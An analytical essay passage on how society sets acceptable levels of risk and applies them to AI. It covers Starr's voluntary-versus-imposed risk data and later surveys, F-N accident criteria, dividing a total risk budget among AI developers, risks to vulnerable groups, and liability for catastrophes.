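Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 countries wanted new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and Russia objected throughout an all-night session. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

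On 21 November the members agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will run until 2028. The members have yet to decide whether the instrument will be binding and how much human control a weapon needs. A phrase as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" would let each army choose its own threshold.

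Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster bombs did. This would avoid the veto, but the largest military powers might stay out, as the United States and Russia did with both bans.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo sets a target date of 1 October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and it could be operating for months before the diplomats in Geneva finish a text.

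## Voluntary and imposed exposure

A misfiring drone can kill the soldier who launched it or a villager who lives nearby, but only the soldier enlisted. Most people would say this difference affects how much risk is acceptable. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how large the effect is.

### Starr's thousandfold difference

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr assumed that a society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers by trial and error. If so, a researcher can use national accident records to work out what dangers people accept, without asking anyone. Economists call this the revealed preferences method.

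Starr plotted the deaths per hour of exposure for each activity against a dollar estimate of its benefit. For voluntary activities such as hunting, skiing and smoking, he mostly used what people spent on them. For involuntary ones, he used their contribution to people's income. Each group lay along its own rough curve, and he concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit. He also thought that accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

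Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reexamined Starr's data and found very little support for the involuntary curve. It had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

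Otway and Cohen then fitted the curves by computer. Accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The curves cross, so the ratio between them isn't fixed. If accepted voluntary risks were 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones at one level of benefit, they would be only about 54 times higher at double that benefit and 3 times higher at quadruple. Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves either, because moving one point could change them completely, and they called any fixed ratio speculative.

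The comparison also depends on whether risk is measured per hour of exposure or per year. Someone might hunt for 50 hours a year, while a person who lives near a power station is exposed for all 8,760. If an hour of hunting is 1,000 times as dangerous as an hour near the power station, the hunter's yearly risk is only about six times the resident's.

### From accepted to acceptable

Even perfect records would show only which risks people tolerated. Otway and Cohen point out that accident statistics measure the actual danger, not what people believed it to be. Starr's method would count decades of leaded petrol use as acceptance of the risk, although few drivers knew that the lead was harming children.

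People may also accept a risk for reasons unrelated to safety. Starr noticed that car travel spread as its risk fell towards the risk of dying from disease, and he took this as a sign of what society considered acceptable. But disposable income roughly quadrupled after inflation while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in a January 1970 *Washington Post* column that he could lower his own risk of electrocution by paying for safe wiring and learning to use appliances carefully. He could not buy such protection from a nuclear accident, and wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate." He wanted the law to shift the burden of risk for untried technologies from the public to the companies that profit from them.

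Starr replied in a 1970 letter that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria" and had only described the trade-offs society already made. That defence is fair, but it also means a regulator can't use the figure of 1,000 to decide what to allow.

A study in Starr's style could easily make the same mistake with AI by counting ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as proof that the public accepts its risks, including the risks to people who have never used it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision without it.

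### Choice, dread, control and benefit

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly about acceptable risk, rather than using Starr's method. In *How safe is safe enough?*, they surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits of these, then said how much safer each one would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. Finally, they scored each one on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risk was.

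Participants wanted the risk to be lower in half of their judgements, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. The level of risk they would accept rose weakly with the benefit (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups). Perceived risk correlated clearly with dread (0.64) and almost not at all with voluntariness (0.08).

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as before, but wanted more safety in only 26% of their judgements. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Voluntariness now seemed to matter more. With the other characteristics held constant, each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale added about 10 points to an activity's perceived risk score, which ranged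 from 17 to 77.

Higher perceived risk does not necessarily mean lower acceptance. Fox-Glassman and Weber also calculated an acceptable risk level for each activity by dividing its perceived risk by the number of times safer participants wanted it to be. Among participants who had rated risks, the five most voluntary activities (skiing, alcohol, mountain climbing, swimming and smoking) had an average acceptable level of 29.5. The five least voluntary (nuclear power, pesticides, electric power, food preservatives and surgery) averaged 25.8, a difference of about 14%. These are ratings rather than death rates, and the sample was small, but a thousandfold greater tolerance for voluntary risk should have produced a larger difference.

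Nobody has worked out how much of Starr's difference is due to choice itself and how much to dread, control, familiarity or benefit, mainly because these characteristics usually occur together. In the 2013 data, involuntary risks also tended to be uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.80), new (0.71) and poorly understood by the people exposed (0.64). The correlation with dread was weaker (0.39). Nuclear power, for example, was rated involuntary, uncontrollable, dreaded and catastrophic.

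Electric power helps a little to separate the effect of choice from those of dread and benefit. Participants rated it as fairly involuntary too, but they didn't dread it and gave it the highest benefit score on the list. They wanted it to be only slightly safer, whereas they wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer. This suggests that dread or benefit can outweigh the lack of choice. A statistical model of 30 overlapping items can't separate these effects much further. In the 2013 model, more control was even associated with higher perceived risk, probably because the list included handguns and smoking.

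A better test would describe the same hazard to everyone, with the same death rate and benefit, and vary only whether people had chosen it. Until someone runs a large study of that kind, a multiplier of 1,000 has no good support. Regulators that allow for choice use much smaller multipliers. HSE's upper limit for workers, for example, is ten times its limit for the public. In the Chinese survey described earlier, people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

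### When one person may endanger another

Surveys can't settle whether people are right to care whether a risk is voluntary. Philosophers have given several answers, and each has difficulty with some ordinary case.

**Consent as permission.** On this view, people have a right not to be endangered by others, and they can waive it, as a boxer does by entering the ring. A strict version gives everyone a veto. An ambulance speeding through a town of 100,000 people slightly endangers every pedestrian on its route, and it could never make the trip if the driver needed permission from each of them. If living in the town counts as consent, then so does living near a nuclear plant, and Lederberg's remark about emigrating shows how weak that kind of consent is.

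The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he considers exposing someone acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ambulances easily meet this condition because the people they endanger may need one someday.

A chemical plant is a harder case. Suppose it exposes each of 500 villagers to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and the owner pays for a clinic that lowers each villager's other risks by 2 in 10,000. Every villager is safer than before the plant arrived. But if the owner makes £50 million a year and the clinic costs £200,000, the villagers could reasonably call the exchange unfair. Hansson's test gives them grounds to object because it requires equity as well as advantage, but it doesn't specify how large their share should be.

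**Contractualism.** Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the risk. They compare one person's complaint with another's and don't add up small benefits across many people. Suppose aircraft crashes kill one local resident on the ground every ten years, while the flights save each of several million passengers a few hours. If contractualists compare outcomes, the dead resident has lost far more than any passenger would lose by travelling more slowly, so the flights must stop. If they compare everyone's prospects beforehand, each resident faces a tiny risk and may well use the airport, so nobody has a strong complaint. The second comparison gives the more believable answer, but it depends on the residents benefiting from the flights.

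In cost-benefit analysis, a death counts the same whether or not the victim chose the risk. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) argues that society overreacts to some unlikely but vivid dangers and does too little about voluntary risks such as cars and diet. It adds that people who don't share the cost of reducing a risk are likely to demand too much safety. The villagers near the chemical plant might ask for any safeguard, however expensive, if the owner had to pay for it.

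Suppose a government has £10 million, which could prevent either ten deaths among motorcyclists or two among people who live near a plant. Cost-benefit analysis favours saving the motorcyclists. If the government used Starr's ratio to weight the deaths, it would save the two residents instead, and it would do so even if the money could save 1,900 motorcyclists, which is very hard to defend.

A simple count of deaths would let a plant's owner leave out a safeguard that would save two residents and instead pay for training that would save three motorcyclists. The residents could fairly object that their lives weren't the owner's to trade. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* questions the charge that society manages risk badly, and considers whether risk is shared fairly as well as how many people die.

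These views conflict less if each is applied to the decisions it suits. Counting deaths equally makes sense when a government is deciding where to spend its safety budget, but it is a poor guide to whether a company may endanger people for its own profit. Hansson's test seems the most useful for the company's case. It doesn't require permission from everyone exposed, which nobody could collect, but the company still has to show what those people get in return.

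### Five people exposed to AI

Whether someone has chosen a risk is usually a matter of degree. To have a real choice, they must know about the risk, have an alternative at the start, and be able to leave later. A patient, for example, may be able to choose between hospitals but can't walk out in the middle of an operation. Sharing in the benefit doesn't make a risk voluntary, but it can help to make an imposed risk fair.

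The table scores five people on each part, where 0 means little or none, 1 means some and 2 means a good deal. The scores are rough judgements about a typical case.

| Person | Knowledge | Real alternative | Ability to leave | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who uses a chatbot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worker told to use an AI agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
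| Pedestrian near a driverless taxi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who never uses AI but could die in an AI-assisted attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest of the first three scores in each row is a better guide to how voluntary the exposure is than the row's total, because a strength in one part of a choice doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, someone who has ten alternatives but doesn't know that a product is dangerous hasn't accepted the danger.

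The chatbot user scores highest overall but gets only 1 for knowledge, because OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT responds badly in a crisis. The other scores would be lower for someone who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot or had nobody else to talk to.

The worker can refuse the agent only by risking their job, and may gain little from using it, since most of the savings go to the employer. A programmer with three job offers could refuse fairly easily, but a warehouse worker with rent due on Friday probably couldn't. Because the employer controls the tool and the workload, it should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and a worker's signed consent form adds very little to that case.

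The patient gets most of the benefit if the AI catches a tumour that a doctor would have missed. But the patient may have learned about the AI from one line on a form. An unconscious patient in an emergency department would score 0 on all three parts of the choice. Someone who signs up for an AI acne prescription in Utah is closer to the chatbot user, because acne can wait and the patient can stop using the cream.

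The pedestrian can often see that a car has no driver, but can't see its crash rate or easily avoid the streets where it runs. The taxi might still be acceptable on Hansson's view. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a pedestrian gains from them without riding in one. That argument fails for a company whose cars are safer for passengers but more dangerous for pedestrians.

The person who never uses AI has no choice. The chance that they may one day take a medicine that AI helped to discover is a weak argument for a 1 in the last column. Nobody has promised them the medicine, and a developer could use the same argument to justify almost any risk to almost anyone. To meet Hansson's test, the developer would have to show that the dangerous activity also benefits the people it endangers. A company that helps hospitals fix their security flaws before it releases a hacking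 model has a better case than one that points to medical progress in general.

Experts see a similar gap between the people at risk and those in control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from several countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing them. They also estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach.

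### What the public says it would accept

Recent polls mostly measure which rules people want, not how much risk they would accept. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), from Safe AI Campaign, a group that campaigns for regulation, 46% of Australians said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. These results don't give regulators a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

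*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked the public about the use of generative AI in legal disputes. On average, respondents rated the risks 3.0 out of 5 for severity and 3.6 out of 5 for how widely people would feel them. Questions about a single use are probably more informative than questions about AI in general, because people may well accept AI in a small-claims dispute but reject it in a weapon.

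The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. The pollster contacted them by text message and through an online panel, and weighted the results to match the population. Most said they had a basic or working knowledge of AI, but few claimed to be experts, so their answers about acceptable risk would depend heavily on what the pollster told them about the risks.

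The most direct evidence comes from an Australian survey of 933 people, whose technical report is dated November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and the toll at about 150 deaths a year.

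It isn't clear how that standard would apply to AI, because nobody has settled what corresponds to a flight. If a conversation did, and people held a billion of them a day, a risk of 1 in 30 million per conversation would allow about 12,000 deaths a year. If the standard were based on total deaths per year instead, it would allow 150. Respondents also gave up nothing by asking for the higher level of safety.

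Noetel's figure of 4,000 comes from comparing that standard with forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. It implies an average of about 600,000 deaths a year. Because that average is taken over possible futures, most of which contain no such catastrophe, and the forecasts are very uncertain, the comparison is much weaker evidence than the survey.

The survey also found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. These answers may overstate how much people would sacrifice for safety, since someone who expects little benefit from AI would not give up much by waiting.

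In another question, half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This trade looks excellent for an individual. Someone with 40 years left to live would, on average, gain almost 20 years and lose less than five months, even if the catastrophe killed everyone. Those who refused may have doubted the promised benefits, or they may have cared about more than their own lifespan, such as their children or the survival of humanity.

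The other half were apparently more open to the trade-off, but they could not accept it only for themselves. An adult can try an AI acne cream without affecting a neighbour who would rather not, but a 1% risk of global catastrophe falls on everyone, including the people who refused it.

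## How the risk is spread among people

A risk can be negligible for each person and still cause many deaths if enough people are exposed to it. HSE treats a 1 in a million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable. If a chatbot exposed each of a billion users to that risk, about 1,000 of them would die every year. For the 20 neighbours of the chemical site in the earlier example, the same risk would mean an average of one death every 50,000 years.

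A high total can still be worth accepting. HSE says that electricity carries roughly the same individual risk in Britain but saves many more people than it kills, for example by running life-support machines. A chatbot that caused 1,000 deaths a year might be well worth deploying if its medical advice prevented 5,000. But HSE also says that low individual risks can add up to a total that the public will not accept, so a regulator needs to know both the individual risk and the total.

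In its benzene rule, EPA used both the risk to the most exposed person and the total number of cancers. The highest remaining risk to any one person was almost seven times as high near coke plants as near storage tanks, but the expected number of cancers was nearly the same.

Neither figure shows whether people die separately or together. The chatbot's 1,000 deaths a year could come from 1,000 unrelated accidents. They could also be the yearly average for a disaster that kills a million users once in 1,000 years, or all one billion once in a million years. Each user's risk is 1 in a million a year in all three cases.

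### Limits on large accidents

Regulators use F-N criteria to limit large accidents separately. N is a number of deaths, and F is how often an event kills at least N people. Suppose a plant could have a leak that kills 5 people once in 100 years and an explosion that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. Both accidents kill at least 5 people, so events that deadly happen 0.0101 times a year. Events that kill at least 100 happen 0.0001 times a year. Analysts plot F for every N and check that the curve stays below a limit line. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains that the area under the curve is the average number of deaths a year. For this plant, it is 0.06.

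HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident that kills 50 or more people is a single point on such a graph. The plant meets this limit because only the explosion kills that many people, and it happens half as often as the limit allows.

A limit line sets the highest frequency allowed for accidents of each size. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a regulator defines the line by choosing the frequency allowed for a single death, a slope and any cut-offs. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that every point on a line with a slope of 1 has the same average death toll.

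The Dutch nuclear limit has a slope of 2. The Government of the Netherlands' *National Report of the Netherlands for the 10th Review Meeting in 2026* gives a maximum of once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills at least 10 people, and the permitted frequency then falls with the square of the number of deaths. The table extends both limits to a million deaths, using a slope of 1 for HSE:

| Deaths in one event | HSE's figure, extended with a slope of 1 | Dutch nuclear rule |
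|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 (HSE's own figure) | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |

Neither HSE nor the Dutch government designed its rule for events that kill a million people. HSE based its figure on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The Dutch rule counts only people who die within a few weeks, so it could miss many victims of an engineered virus that spread for a year.

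The last Dutch figure is also impossible to check, since 10<sup>15</sup> years is about 70,000 times the age of the universe. By comparison, the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, asks reactor operators in its draft guidance, *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), to show that a large early release of radioactivity would happen less than once in a million years. Applying the Dutch rule to AI would in effect ban any model that could conceivably contribute to a million deaths.

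The two limits differ by a factor of 100 for 10 deaths and by a factor of 10 million for a million deaths. The gap grows entirely because of the slope, which is a moral choice about how much worse it is for people to die together than separately. Regulators have made very different choices. For an event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion.

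### Whether disasters deserve extra weight

Aversion to large accidents dates from the early days of nuclear safety, when an engineer named Farmer built it into a diagram of accident risks. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal (2014) tried to measure this aversion by consulting a panel of nuclear safety professionals. A panel can show how averse professionals are to disasters, but not how averse a regulator should be.

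The Dutch government limits large accidents to avoid large-scale disruption to society. A country's hospitals can cope with 1,000 extra deaths spread over a year, but 1,000 people dying in one city in a day would overwhelm the hospitals there, and other patients would die for lack of treatment. This is a good reason to include those patients in the death toll, but giving each death more weight as well would count the same harm twice.

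A better argument for extra weight is that some disasters leave no chance to recover. Engineers can find and fix the fault after a small accident, but there might be nobody left to do so after one that killed most of a country's population. This supports a steep slope for the largest disasters, but gives little reason for one between 10 deaths and 1,000.

The main objection to giving disasters extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. A regulator might have money for only one of two safeguards. The first prevents an accident that would kill 1,000 people and is expected once in 1,000 years, which saves one life a year on average. The second prevents ten separate deaths a year. If the regulator weights each accident by the square of its deaths, as a slope of 2 implies, the first safeguard scores 1,000 a year and the second scores 10. The regulator would choose the first, and on average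 nine more people would die each year than if it had chosen the second.

Disaster aversion can also conflict with fairness. In a village of 100 people, a 1% chance that everyone dies causes one death on average, the same as the certain death of one named villager. A regulator that cared mainly about avoiding disasters would sacrifice the named villager, while one that wanted people to share risk equally would accept the 1% chance. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) treat equity and catastrophe aversion as separate properties when they compare ways of valuing reductions in the risk of death.

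Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to F-N lines themselves because the lines can give inconsistent answers. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, describe two systems, one that kills 10 people every ten years and one that kills 100 every hundred years. Each exactly meets a limit line with a slope of 1. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their allowances together, the combined system should also exactly meet its limit, but it uses only 55% of the allowance. An operator could therefore merge the two on paper, let both accidents happen 1.8 times as often, and still pass.

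This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit. Evans and Verlander would minimise average harm instead, which avoids the inconsistency. A regulator using their method could still give the worst disasters more weight than their death tolls alone would, but it would have to state how much more. That seems the best approach, with all deaths counted equally except in disasters from which a society might not recover.

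### How limits add up

For AI, a limit could apply to each release, each developer or the whole industry. Suppose the limit for each release is a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster, and ten developers each make five releases a year that just meet it. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 0.5% from a year's releases and about 5% from a decade's. If such a disaster killed 50 people, 0.5% a year would be 25 times HSE's limit, although that limit is for a single industrial site.

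These figures assume that the releases are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), which considers harm from AI systems acting on their own, calls this kind of calculation naive, partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and tighten their controls, which would lower the total.

Downloadable models could raise the yearly chance of a disaster if nobody could withdraw them, because they would accumulate. If 500 were in circulation after ten years, and each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk per year, the chance of a disaster that year would be about 5%.

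Satellite operators have already faced this problem. Each Iridium communications satellite was expected to cause 5.4 casualties per 100,000 re-entries, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 (Ailor, 2020). If all 74 satellites fell, the chance of hitting someone would be 1 in 249.

Newer satellite networks are far larger. ClickOrlando's *FAA warning falling SpaceX satellites will soon pose fatal risk for earthlings* (2023) quotes an FAA forecast that by 2035 falling satellites could injure or kill 0.6 people a year, if the networks grow as expected and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survives re-entry. According to Wattles's *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*, SpaceX asked the agency to correct the report. Even if every satellite met the limit, 6,000 re-entries a year could injure or kill 0.6 people.

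### Dividing a risk budget

A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk and dividing that limit among the sources. The Dutch government limits a person's yearly risk of death from severe accidents to 1 in 100,000 from all sources together and 1 in a million from any one source, so a person could be exposed to ten sources at their full limit without exceeding the total. This works partly because few people live near several nuclear plants. But a model released online can affect people everywhere, so each new developer would use up part of the same total.

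*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a risk budget within a single company. A developer that wanted to improve its model's coding could allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the idea to a system's datasets, hardware and models, where unused budget in one may offset an excess in another.

Such trades are harder to defend when different people bear each risk, as in the earlier example of a driverless fleet that killed fewer car occupants but more cyclists. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. One such risk should be enough if the limit protects particular people, because less online fraud does not help a patient who dies in an attack on a hospital.

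If a total risk budget of 1 in 10,000 a year were divided equally among ten developers, each could have 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 500,000 per release if it made five releases a year. Equal shares are simple, but they would all shrink whenever a new company entered the market. Shares based on revenue would favour established companies. An auction would raise money for the public, but the shares might go to the richest developers rather than those with the most useful models.

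Developers could also trade their shares of the permitted risk, as American power stations have traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide. But nobody can measure a model's risk as directly as sensors in a chimney measure sulphur dioxide, so the cheapest way for a developer to stay within its share might be to produce a lower estimate.

Overlapping risks make the accounting even harder. In the earlier biological example, two rival models gave every group the same help, so a budget based on marginal risk would assign zero risk to both developers. The regulator could instead assign each developer half of the 4 in 10,000 risk that the two models jointly add.

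Nobody can yet add up the industry's limits because companies don't publish suitable figures. Stelling and colleagues recommend in one company review stating the maximum acceptable risk for each type of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. Even a rough budget for total risk would help a regulator see that the limit per release has to halve when the number of releases doubles.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

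A low average can hide a serious risk to a small group. Suppose hospitals use an AI system to decide how urgently to treat 10 million patients a year, and its mistakes kill ten of them. The average risk is 1 in a million. But if all ten are among 20,000 patients with a rare illness that the system misreads, each of those patients faces a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's upper limit for the public.

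Older regulators make some allowance for vulnerable groups. HSE generally advises against new housing where a nearby chemical plant poses a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, but it uses separate criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report the risk to the worst-affected group as well as the average risk.

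The benefits are also unevenly shared. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical countermeasures. A risk threshold measured only in deaths would miss much of that harm.

### People abroad and people not yet born

National regulators have little reason to protect foreigners. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If a model's harms fell evenly across the world and an American regulator counted only American deaths, a safeguard that prevented 24 deaths would appear to prevent one.

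Other governments can do little about this on their own. Kenya could ban a model, but criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack Kenyan hospitals. Cooperation is difficult even between neighbours with an obvious shared danger. The Dutch Safety Board's *Netherlands* found that the country needed to work more closely with Belgium and Germany to prepare properly for a cross-border nuclear accident. At a minimum, a regulator should count deaths equally wherever they occur, and let other governments see the risk estimates and object.

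Future people can't object, and discounting, a common method in economics, can make their deaths count for very little. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 19 deaths a century from now count the same as one today. Discounting makes sense for money because money invested now grows, but a death in 2126 is no less bad for the person who dies than a death today.

F-N lines leave out people who would never be born because of a disaster. On a line with a slope of 1, killing all 8 billion people alive counts as only eight times as bad as killing one billion, even though humanity could recover only from the smaller disaster. Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters, and HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for irreversible harm to them. Excessive caution can also harm people, including patients who die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped find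 sooner.

### Compensation and liability

A developer could pay people for the risk it imposes on them. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per prevented death, a risk of 1 in a million would mean paying each person about £2.26 a year, or about £2.3 billion a year for a billion people. A large company might be able to afford that, but few people would notice the money, and it would not let them refuse the risk. The company would do more good by spending the same sum on protecting hospitals from attack, which would also reduce the risk.

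Payments based on what people would pay for safety are also unfair because poor people can't pay as much as rich people to avoid the same risk. A developer could therefore save money by endangering the poor. Adler and colleagues examine this effect of wealth and show that other ways of measuring social welfare don't necessarily rank safety measures the same way as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

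Developers could also pay for harm after it occurs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that frontier developers carry the same kind of liability for AI catastrophes as nuclear operators do for accidents. This liability would be capped, strict (victims would not have to prove negligence) and exclusive (only the developer would be liable). Developers would have to buy insurance, which would help to pay victims if a company could not. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, but does not see liability as a substitute for regulation.

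This could make a moderate, unequal burden fairer, because the company that profited would pay victims or their families. Proving that a particular model contributed to an attack would still be hard, especially for victims abroad. It would not work for the largest disasters. With a £10 billion limit, the families of a million victims would receive £10,000 for each death, less than half a percent of HSE's figure, and if a disaster killed everyone, no one could pay or receive compensation.
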